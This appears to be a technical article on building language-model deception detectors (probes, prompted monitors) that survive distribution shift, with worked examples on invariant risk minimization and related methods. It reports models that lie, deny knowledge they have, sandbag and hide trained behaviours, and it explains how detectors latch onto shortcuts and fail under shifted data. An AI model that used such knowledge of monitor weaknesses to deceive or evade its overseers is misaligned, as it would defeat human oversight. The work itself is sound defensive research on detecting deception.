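# Building deception and misbehaviour detectors that hold up under distribution shift

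## What a deception detector measures and how its data can shift

A deception detector is a program that scores a language model's replies for signs that the model is lying or otherwise misleading someone. Some detectors use only the text, and others use the numbers that the model computes as it produces the text. Developers would like to use detectors to audit models before release, monitor models in use and investigate incidents. A recurring problem is that a detector can do almost perfectly on data that resemble its training data but badly on a new kind of lie, a different prompt or another model. One proposed solution is invariance training, in which the detector learns from several distinct sources of data and keeps only the patterns that predict deception equally well in all of them.

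### What detectors read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of thousands of numbers, and these vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The usual version is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. It has a vector of weights w, one for each number in the activation vector x, and a constant b. Its score for a single token is

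w·x + b

which means multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the products and adding the constant. The score s of a whole reply is the average over its tokens. Training adjusts w and b until 1/(1 + e^(−s)) comes out close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones. Whoever runs the probe then picks a threshold, and the probe flags every reply that scores above it.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. The extra work is one dot product per reply (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, *The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their best probes roughly matched language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

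A fine-tuned classifier is a language model whose weights have been adjusted for the detection task. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave models from Google's Gemma 3 family transcripts that ended in a question such as "Did you lie?" and trained them to answer A for yes or B for no. A prompted monitor relies on instructions instead of this training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had GPT-5.5 Pro read a model's transcript, including its written reasoning, and rate from 0 to 10 its confidence that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. Both designs require running a language model an extra time for every reply they check, which can double the cost of running the service if the monitor is as capable as the model it checks.

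Some detectors are hybrids. Cooney and colleagues also asked the model, after its reply, whether it had lied, and trained a probe on the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For another detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classified the probabilities it gave to each answer.

Researchers call a detector white-box if it uses the model's internals and black-box if it uses only what the model writes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) points out that a model with a secret goal it always denies may leave no evidence in its text. But a language model used as a black-box monitor can apply broad knowledge of the world to cases it has never seen, while a white-box probe starts from random weights and learns only from its training examples. The team therefore expects generalisation to be harder for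 white-box methods, and considers the question under-explored.

### Lies, deception and misbehaviour

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green therefore lies only if it still believes otherwise. Some researchers, including Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *The MASK Benchmark*, also require that the model intend its audience to accept the statement as true. Under either definition, honesty is separate from accuracy, so a model that repeats a misconception it holds is inaccurate but honest.

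As a working definition, a model's "belief" is what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. For MASK, a set of 1,500 test cases, Ren and colleagues asked the model each question three times in neutral terms, then compared its answers with what it said under pressure, such as when writing as a company's press officer.

Deception is broader than lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model can do that by leaving things out, and a lie detector misses this because it scores only assertions. Misbehaviour is broader still, since an agent that poisons a later model's training data misbehaves even if it never says anything false.

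Which of these targets a detector should hit depends on its use. For general auditing, Cooney and colleagues argue, a detector can earn its place by picking up something merely correlated with lying. A safety argument that rests on what a model believes needs much more. (Whether researchers can label examples of strategic deception with any confidence is a dispute of its own.)

### Where the examples come from

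On-policy data are replies that the monitored model produced. Off-policy data are texts that someone else wrote and presented as the model's reply. On-policy lies are closer to the lies a monitor will have to detect, but they take work to elicit and label, so much training data is off-policy.

The standard training set for probes consists of instruction pairs, in which the same reply appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and the reply begins "The blue whale is the". Since the words of the reply are identical, the probe has to find a trace of the instruction in the activations. The team also left out the last five tokens of every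 reply so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

Model organisms are models that researchers have trained to show a bad behaviour, so that they know what a detector should find. FAR.AI's team made one that always uses the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denies doing so.

### Environments, shortcuts and kinds of shift

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one type of lie, one style of prompt or one model. Let X be the detector's input, such as the activations, Y the label (honest or deceptive), and E the environment. In the notation of *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution P(X, Y | E) differs between the training environment and the one where the detector has to work.

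Ordinary training takes no account of environments. It pools all n examples and looks for the detector f with the smallest average error,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a detector to minimize its average loss on the training data. ERM will use any feature that lowers this average, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

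A probe can rely on a shortcut as crude as which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets to recognise malicious prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those eleven, identifying a prompt's source also revealed its label. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 96.6% of the time. Fomin measured the effect by comparing AUROC in two tests. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example (here a malicious prompt, elsewhere a deceptive reply) scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored 0.996 when every dataset was represented in training and 0.912 when tested on datasets left out of training one at a time.

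Al Zami and colleagues found a shortcut specific to lies. In one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knew. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. One of their own detectors, built from role-plays of characters who feign ignorance, worked in much the same way, flagging 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials.

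Shifts differ in which part of the joint distribution moves, and a detector can survive one sort and fail under another.

**Changed inputs.** P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance that a given input is deceptive, stays the same. An example is a probe that is trained on lies in English and then tested on other languages. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 1.000 for such a probe on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The result includes a check for reliance on prompt length, in which neutral filler made the honest prompts as long as the lying ones. Changed inputs need not harm a detector, but they do when its rule fits only the kind of inputs it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that their simpler probes failed on long prompts after training on short ones.

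**Changed prevalence.** The share of deceptive examples, P(Y), changes, while the lies and honest replies themselves look the same as before. Hopkins and colleagues trained and tested on half lies and half truths, but in the settings they built, the models lied in over 76% of cases involving sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and in less than about 32% of cases where a user's opinion invited agreement. Rates also vary by model, from 27% to 63% across ten early-2025 models that Ren and colleagues tested on MASK.

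A change in the prevalence of lies changes the share of a detector's flags that are correct, but not its AUROC or its error rates within each class. If a detector catches 75% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, 99% of its flags are correct on a balanced test set. But if one reply in a thousand is a lie, then out of 100,000 replies the detector catches 75 of the 100 lies and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 7% of its flags are correct.

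The **relation between feature and label**, P(Y | X), can itself change, and this shift exposes shortcuts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clean example. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned to read either one. With rivals the two are always opposite. On a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

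A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. This probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Still, data from a second environment can distinguish the two readings, which no number of ally conversations could have done, and this is the intuition behind invariance training.

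### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

AUROC measures only ranking, but a monitor in use has to decide whether to flag each reply, so it needs a threshold. Its two error rates are then the false positive rate, which is the share of honest replies it flags, and the share of deceptive replies it misses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive replies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is again no better than chance. Researchers commonly set a lie detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of replies to ordinary, harmless instructions, and keep that threshold for every test.

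Suppose a detector's scores for honest replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for deceptive replies are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the deceptive score is higher with probability 0.98, which is the AUROC. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest replies and catches 75% of deceptive ones.

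Suppose a new system prompt adds the same vector d to the activations of every reply. The scores of honest and deceptive replies all shift by w·d, so their ranking stays the same, but the old threshold is now off by w·d.

| Change in every score | AUROC | Honest replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 0.93 |
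| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.69 |
| Down by 3 | 0.98 | almost none | 1% | 0.50 |

When the scores rise by 1, the false positive rate goes from 1% to about 9%, but AUROC does not reflect the increase. Balanced accuracy improves because it gives lies half the weight, however rare they are. With one lie per thousand replies, the share of flags that are correct would drop from 7% to 1%.

Al Zami and colleagues report a result close to the bottom row. One of their probes ranked the false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's fixed threshold. Small choices in setting the threshold can also change the measured detection rate a great deal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that its probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive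 rate, though later tests have tempered this early result. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across replies, when it should have used the average score of each reply. Correcting this lowered detection on one test set from 96% to 73.2%.

If the scores have all shifted together, a sample of honest replies from the new environment is enough to reset the threshold. If the detector relies on a shortcut, its ranking can fail along with its threshold, and its developers may have no labelled lies from the new environment to retrain it on. They would have to remove the shortcut beforehand, using only the environments they already have. Can training for invariance remove it and produce a detector that keeps working?

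## The theory of invariant prediction, from ICP to IRM

Methods for invariant prediction come from statistics, where researchers wanted to tell causes from correlations. If one variable causes another, the relation between them should hold when other parts of the system change, while a correlation that arises some other way may weaken or reverse. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) later adapted the idea to neural networks, and its method (IRM) is the one that someone training a lie detector could use most directly.

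### Invariant causal prediction

ICP needs measurements of an outcome Y and of several candidate predictors, taken in more than one environment. The environments can be planned experiments, but they can also be different places or periods in which unknown influences disturbed the data. The method assumes that some set S* of the predictors satisfies

Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε

in every environment, with the same constant μ, the same weights γ and the same distribution of the noise ε, which must be independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors can have any distribution, and a different one in each environment. In other words, for someone who knows the values of the variables in S*, learning which environment an example came from adds nothing about Y.

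The direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as no environment interferes with Y itself and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. Leaving out a direct cause, or replacing it with a variable further back in the causal chain, can break the invariance.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, and test whether Y has the same conditional distribution given S in all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares the residuals (actual values minus predicted ones) in each environment with those in the others. If their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain, ICP rejects S.
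2. Collect all the sets that the test did not reject.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every one of those sets.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene activity data from undisturbed cells and from cells in which biologists had knocked out a gene. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout data, so the empty set fails. The distribution of YMR321C's activity given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, was about the same in both kinds of data, so the set containing only YPL273W passes.

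Several sets may pass the test, and the data cannot show which of them is S*. But if S* is among them, any variable that appears in all of them must belong to S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, which researchers usually set at 5%, so the reported set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

When S* is the set of direct causes, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that everything ICP reports is a direct cause of Y, though ICP may miss some direct causes. With a single environment, the empty set passes trivially, so the intersection is empty and ICP reports nothing. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes ICP can identify. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify every direct cause if, for each variable other than Y, there is an experiment that fixes that variable alone at an unusual value. A single extra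 environment can also be enough if it disturbs all the predictors at once. Real data are often less informative, and Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that the intersection is often empty.

### A worked example

Suppose that an outcome y has one cause, x1, and one effect, x2:

y = x1 + noise with variance 1

x2 = y + noise with variance s²

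All the variables have mean zero. In environment A, x1 has variance 1 and s² is 1. In environment B, both are 4. There are four sets to test, and with enough data ICP would reach these verdicts:

| Set | Best weights in A | Best weights in B | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 | Rejected |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| x2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 | Rejected |
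| x1 and x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Rejected |

The joint weights change because x2 is a noisier copy of y in B than in A, so the best predictor in B gives x2 less weight. Only x1 has the same relation to y in both environments, so ICP reports it as a cause.

Using x1 alone gives a squared error of 1 in both environments, while the best joint predictors achieve 0.5 and 0.8. Using x1 alone helps when the link between y and x2 changes. If x2 becomes −y plus noise, with the variances otherwise as in A, the joint predictor from A has a squared error of 3.5, which is worse than always predicting zero (an error of 2). The predictor based on x1 still has an error of 1.

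Ordinary training (ERM) on equal amounts of data from A and B does not avoid the problem. It gives weights of 0.71 on x1 and 0.29 on x2, a compromise between the two environments, and its error after the reversal is 2.06.

In lie detection, y is how deceptive a reply is, x1 is a trace of intent to deceive in the model's activations, and x2 is a style cue that deceptive replies happen to share, such as a flat denial of knowledge. A and B are two datasets in which the cue predicts deception with different reliability. The reversal is a dataset where the honest replies have the cue, much like the honest denials that misled one of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors.

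### Why ICP does not fit activations

The example has two predictors, so it has four sets. A layer with 4,096 activations has 2^4096 sets, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Limiting the search to sets of exactly five activations still leaves almost 10^16.

Faster algorithms help only in favourable cases. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider the simpler question of whether any non-empty set of variables has the same nonzero best weights in two environments. They prove that answering it is NP-hard even for linear models. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all such cases in time polynomial in the number of variables. Approximations can still work on particular data. Wu and colleagues, for example, replaced the tests with a probability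 for each variable and ran their method on 6,169 features from gene experiments without checking every set.

A deeper obstacle is that single activations are not meaningful variables. A trace of intent is more likely to be a direction in activation space, spread over many activations that also carry other information. Mixing the two variables of the worked example shows what this does to ICP. Suppose the available measurements are

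z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

The best weights on (z1, z2) are (0.5, 0) in A and (0.5, 0.3) in B, so the joint set fails. Each variable also fails alone, because the best weight on z1 changes from 0.5 in A to 0.43 in B, and the best weight on z2 changes from −0.5 to −0.2. The empty set fails as before. ICP therefore rejects all four sets, although the invariant variable can still be recovered from the data as (z1 + z2)/2. Selecting variables cannot produce that combination. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly argue that the causes and effects in an image are the things the camera recorded, so it would be odd to look for causation between pixels.

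### Invariant risk minimization

IRM learns the combination. It divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average loss, or risk, in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

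where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. This is a two-level problem because checking a candidate Φ means solving another minimization, to find the best classifier, in each environment. A representation qualifies only if one classifier is best in all of them.

If Φ passes on both x1 and x2, the best classifier is (0.5, 0.5) in A and (0.8, 0.2) in B, so no single classifier satisfies the constraint. If Φ passes on only x1, the best weight is 1 in both A and B. The same holds if the data arrive as z1 and z2, because Φ can recover x1 as (z1 + z2)/2.

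For common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average of Y for a given value of the features is the same in every environment. If deceptive replies are labelled 1 and honest ones 0, the share of deceptive replies among those with the same features must be the same in every dataset.

This requirement is weaker than ICP's, which covers the whole distribution of Y. Suppose the noise in y had variance 2 in environment B and 1 in A. ICP would reject x1, because the residuals vary more in B. IRM would keep it, since the best weight on x1 is still 1 in both environments.

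**The gradient penalty.** Solving an inner problem for every candidate Φ is impractical in a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation, IRMv1. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single number w that multiplies the prediction. Training holds w at 1 and minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures how the risk in environment e would change if all the predictions grew by a small percentage. If it is zero, no small rescaling can improve the predictions there. A negative derivative means the predictions are too small in magnitude, and a positive one means they are too large. The penalty squares the derivative so that positive and negative values cannot cancel out.

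In the worked example, the derivatives cancel under ERM. With weights of 0.71 and 0.29, the derivative is −0.24 in A and +0.24 in B, because the predictor relies too little on x2 for A and too much for B. The two derivatives add up to zero, so this doesn't show in the pooled data, but their squares don't add up to zero. Only two linear predictors have a penalty of zero in both environments. One gives x1 a weight of 1 and ignores x2, and the other always predicts zero.

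The penalty weight λ sets the balance between predictive power and invariance. At λ = 0 the objective reduces to the sum of the risks, so IRMv1 is the same as ERM when the environments are equally large. Raising λ increases the penalty for using features with an unstable relation to the label. In the example, even a very large λ should in principle lead to x1, which has a total error of 2 over the two environments, compared with 7 for the constant zero, but training can get stuck at the constant. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public reimplementation, reports this as the most common failure when the penalty was too heavy. The network gave the same output for every image, and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

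**What the theory promises.** Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models whose inputs are a scrambled mixture of stable and unstable variables, like z1 and z2. Let d be the number of inputs and r the number of independent directions that Φ keeps. If the training environments differ enough from one another and number more than about

d − r + d/r

then a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all the environments that the theory allows. These include any change to the inputs, however large, as long as the average of Y given its causes stays the same and its noise stays within limits.

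For a layer of 4,096 activations, the formula gives about 8,200 environments if Φ keeps a single direction, and about a dozen if it keeps all but ten. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations. Later work found cases where IRM or IRMv1 fails.

IRMv1 also checks only one kind of change to the classifier, a rescaling. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removes that restriction by treating the environments as players in a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the prediction is their average. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the risk in its own environment. When no environment's risk can be reduced further by changing its classifier alone, the averaged classifier on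 top of Φ is an invariant predictor. This holds for many nonlinear classifiers too.

### Three related methods

Other methods also train on several environments but impose a different condition, and the worked example separates them well.

**Risk extrapolation.** IRM compares the best classifiers in different environments, while V-REx compares the risks directly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives its objective as

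Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

where m is the number of environments. At β = 0 this is the sum of the risks, as in ERM, and a very large β makes equal risks the overriding aim, even if that means doing worse in the easiest environment. The reasoning is that if the risk barely changes between the training environments, it should not change much when the same differences become more extreme. In the example, the risks in A and B are equal only for a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, so V-REx finds the invariant predictor.

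V-REx can also help when only the distribution of inputs changes. Every predictor based on all the inputs is then already invariant, so IRM offers nothing beyond ERM, but V-REx still narrows the gap in risk between environments. However, its penalty does not distinguish a poor predictor from an environment that is hard for any predictor. If the noise in y has variance 2 in B, the risks of using x1 alone are 1 and 2. A very large β then moves the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the predictor uses the shortcut again. This could matter for lie detection whenever one kind of lie is inherently harder to recognise than another.

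**Group distributionally robust optimization.** Group DRO minimizes the risk in the worst group:

minimize maxₑ Rᵉ

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) defines groups by combining the label with a known shortcut. In its bird photographs, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and the few that appear on land form their own group. In lie detection, an equivalent group would be deceptive replies that lack the usual style cue. Defining groups this way requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and label it in the training data.

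Minimizing the worst group's risk protects against any mixture of the training groups, but a reversed correlation can lie outside all such mixtures. With A and B as the groups, B is always the harder one, so group DRO chooses the best predictor for B, which has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and still uses x2. The method also stops working in a network that fits every training example perfectly, because no group has any loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needed much stronger regularization than usual (a heavy penalty on large weights, or stopping training early). A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can also fit its training set perfectly.

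*Anchor regression* (2018) uses extra variables, called anchors, that record where differences between data sources come from. When the anchor is the environment's label, the squared prediction error splits into the variation of the residuals within each environment and the squared average residual of each environment. Anchor regression multiplies the second part by a number γ. At γ = 1 it is ordinary regression, and a larger γ protects against larger shifts in these averages.

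Anchor regression would suit the earlier example in which a system prompt added the same vector to every activation, because that shift changes the average score. It doesn't help with x2, because all the variables in A and B have mean zero. There is no difference in averages to penalize, so anchor regression returns the ERM weights.

The following table assumes equal amounts of data from A and B, and large values of λ and β. The last column gives the error after the link to x2 reverses.

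| Method | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error in A | Error in B | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| Anchor regression | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| V-REx | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IRMv1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The example favours V-REx and IRMv1 because it contains a perfectly stable variable and two environments that expose the unstable one. Real data from language models may not have these properties.

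### What IRM would mean for a probe

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used IRMv1 to train text classifiers of the same form as a probe. They trained a single linear layer on 768 numbers per text from a frozen language model, once with ERM and once with IRMv1, so the two training runs differed only in the objective.

For a logistic regression probe, let s be the score of a reply, p the probability of deception that the probe derives from it, and y its label. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is then the average of

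s · (p − y)

over the replies in one environment. Training squares this average for every environment, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the usual loss.

Suppose a probe reads only a style cue, which matches the label in 90% of replies in one environment and 70% in another. Training with ERM sets the probe's confidence to the pooled rate, 80%. The derivative in IRMv1's penalty is then −0.14 in the first environment, where the probe should be more confident, and +0.14 in the second, where it should be less confident. If the probe instead read a trace of intent that matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, ERM would set its confidence to 75%, and the derivative would be zero in both, so there would be no penalty. If the probe could use only one of these features, ERM would favor the cue, and IRMv1 with a large enough λ would favor the trace.

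**Choosing the environments.** How the probe's developers define the environments largely determines what the probe learns. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) argue that when nobody knows the causal structure behind a text, the choice of environments defines which correlations are spurious. They warn against expecting benefits from an arbitrary split. For instance, dividing one dataset at random produces environments with the same distribution, so every shortcut looks stable across them.

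Types of lie are a natural choice of environment. One environment might contain false denials of knowledge, another invented facts and a third insincere agreement with a user. Each must also contain honest replies. A cue such as "denies knowing the answer" would predict deception well in the first environment but poorly in the others, so IRM would penalise a detector for relying on it. Using prompt styles as environments could similarly discourage shortcuts based on the wording of an instruction.

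IRM removes only features whose relationship to the label varies across the training environments. If every environment consists of instruction pairs, a trace of the instruction to deceive predicts the label equally well in all of them, so IRM will keep that feature even if it is absent when a model lies without being told to. To expose this shortcut, the developers would need at least one environment with uninstructed lies.

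Peters and colleagues require that the split into environments not depend on Y or anything Y causes. Sorting transcripts by whether the reply contains a denial would break this rule when the lie causes the denial, and could make a sound feature look unstable.

In the worked example, x1 causes y. With instruction pairs the order is reversed, because the instruction sets the label and the activations come afterwards. IRM can still work if a trace is an effect of the label, but Grunenwald and colleagues point out that the class proportions, here the share of lies, must then be the same in every environment.

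For example, suppose a trace appears in 80% of lies and 20% of honest replies in every environment. If half the replies are lies, 80% of the replies with the trace are deceptive. If one reply in ten is a lie, only 31% are. The trace is as reliable as before, but IRM would treat it as unstable. Hopkins and colleagues found that lying rates differ widely between settings, so developers would have to balance lies and honest replies within each environment before training.

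**Models as environments.** A detector that has to work on future models would ideally learn from several existing ones, but we cannot train a probe by simply pooling their activations. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that all environments describe the same variables under different conditions. Activations of separately trained models do not meet this assumption. The vectors may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. A weight vector fitted to one model is therefore meaningless for the other, so IRM has no common classifier to find.

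The developers would first have to bring the models into a shared space. One way is to run the same texts through two models and fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Another is to use measurements that have the same meaning for every model, such as the probabilities of its answers to a fixed list of questions, which Cooney and colleagues used in one of their detectors. Variants fine-tuned from the same base model are easier to align because their activations have the same layout and probably still correspond, at least roughly. If a learned map captures the style of a text well but the trace of intent badly, the trace will look unstable across models, and IRM will discard the feature the detector needs.

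## Where the theoretical guarantees fail

IRM found the stable feature in the worked example, which had a single shortcut, two very different environments and unlimited data. Training sets for lie detectors do not meet all these conditions, and several groups have since proved that IRM and related methods can fail when the conditions do not hold.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model of classification. When the model is applied to lie detection, each reply has some stable features, whose average for each class (lies or honest replies) is the same in every environment, and dₑ shortcut features, whose averages differ between environments. All the features have normally distributed noise, and the detector receives a mixture of them. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each of E environments,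 so sampling error does not cause the failures.

For linear mixtures, if E is larger than dₑ, every non-trivial solution that meets IRM's constraint ignores the shortcuts, apart from degenerate cases. If E is dₑ or less, some solutions that meet the constraint use shortcuts and have a lower risk than the best stable predictor. IRM picks the lowest-risk solution that meets its constraint, so in this case it picks one that relies on shortcuts.

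Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail because unstable shortcuts can add up to something that looks stable. Suppose a trace of intent averages 1 in lies and −1 in honest replies in every environment. Two style cues average 2 and 1 in the lies of environment A, but 1 and 2 in the lies of environment B, with the signs reversed for honest replies. All the noise is independent and has variance 1. Neither cue is stable alone, but their sum averages 3 for lies in both environments, so the same classifier on the trace and the sum is best in both. It makes about 1% errors, compared with 16% for the trace alone. IRM therefore selects this classifier, and ordinary training (ERM) on equal amounts of data from A and B learns it too. If both cues change sign in a new environment, the classifier is wrong 93% of the time.

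A third environment where the cues averaged 2 and 2 would expose the coincidence. Each new environment adds one equation that a combination of shortcuts must satisfy, and dₑ shortcuts give dₑ unknowns. A dozen lie types can therefore rule out at most eleven dimensions of shortcuts. Nobody knows how many shortcut dimensions a layer of 4,096 activations contains. The number could be far below 4,096, because only directions whose link to deception varies across lie types count. But even if there were only 100, a dozen lie types would leave at least 89 that IRM could still use.

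For nonlinear detectors, such as fine-tuned classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that having many training environments does not guarantee that IRM will avoid shortcuts. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and all features everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero because almost no training examples fall in the second region. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions, that share can be as small as 3 in 100 trillion. An environment that differs enough from all the training environments falls almost entirely in the second region, where the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. The theorem does not show that training will find such a predictor, but a low penalty cannot rule it out. The same problem affects V-REx and similar objectives.

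One proposed repair is an information bottleneck, which penalises features for carrying more information about the input than the prediction needs. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) proves that combining it with invariance fixes key failures when the stable features already contain all the information about the label. Dropping a shortcut then loses no information about the label. In the example above, the cues reduce errors from 16% to 1%, so a bottleneck would be less likely to remove them.

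Collecting more types of lie can also leave a detector with fewer invariant features to use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how the set of features invariant across all environments shrinks as the number of environments grows. A feature shared by false denials and sandbagging, but absent from invented facts, would drop out of that set once all three were in the training data. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) proposes partitioning the environments and relaxing the requirement that features be invariant across all of them. This improved on IRM in experiments where a suitable partition was available, but finding one is difficult when the shifts are complex. For lie detection, a developer would have to guess which known types of lie future ones will resemble.

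### IRMv1 is not IRM

IRM's full constraint compares a classifier with every alternative on the same features, while IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes an example with only two binary features in which this difference matters.

The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature X1 matches it in 90% of cases in every environment. Feature X2 matches it in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's score when both features indicate a lie and when only X1 does, along with its squared-error loss (with a factor of one half). The last row is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight λ grows.

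| Predictor | Score, both features | Score, X1 only | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1's predictor relies on the unstable feature even more than ERM's does, yet its penalty is zero. When both features indicate a lie, the correct averages in the two training environments are 0.95 and 0.93, so the predictor's score of 0.96 is slightly too high. When only X1 indicates a lie, the correct averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its score of 0.29 is too low. The penalty is zero because scaling up all the scores slightly would improve the low ones and worsen the high ones, and these effects cancel in both environments. The predictor violates the full constraint, which allows the two scores to change separately.

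Adding environments does not help if X2 matches the label more than 72% of the time in each one. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss, which most probes use.

For a detector with a fixed threshold, IRMv1 would do no better than ERM here, because both rank the four feature combinations in the same order. A threshold just below the top score catches 72% of lies and flags 2% of honest replies in the first training environment. In the test environment, it catches 9% of lies and flags 9% of honest replies, which is no better than flagging at random.

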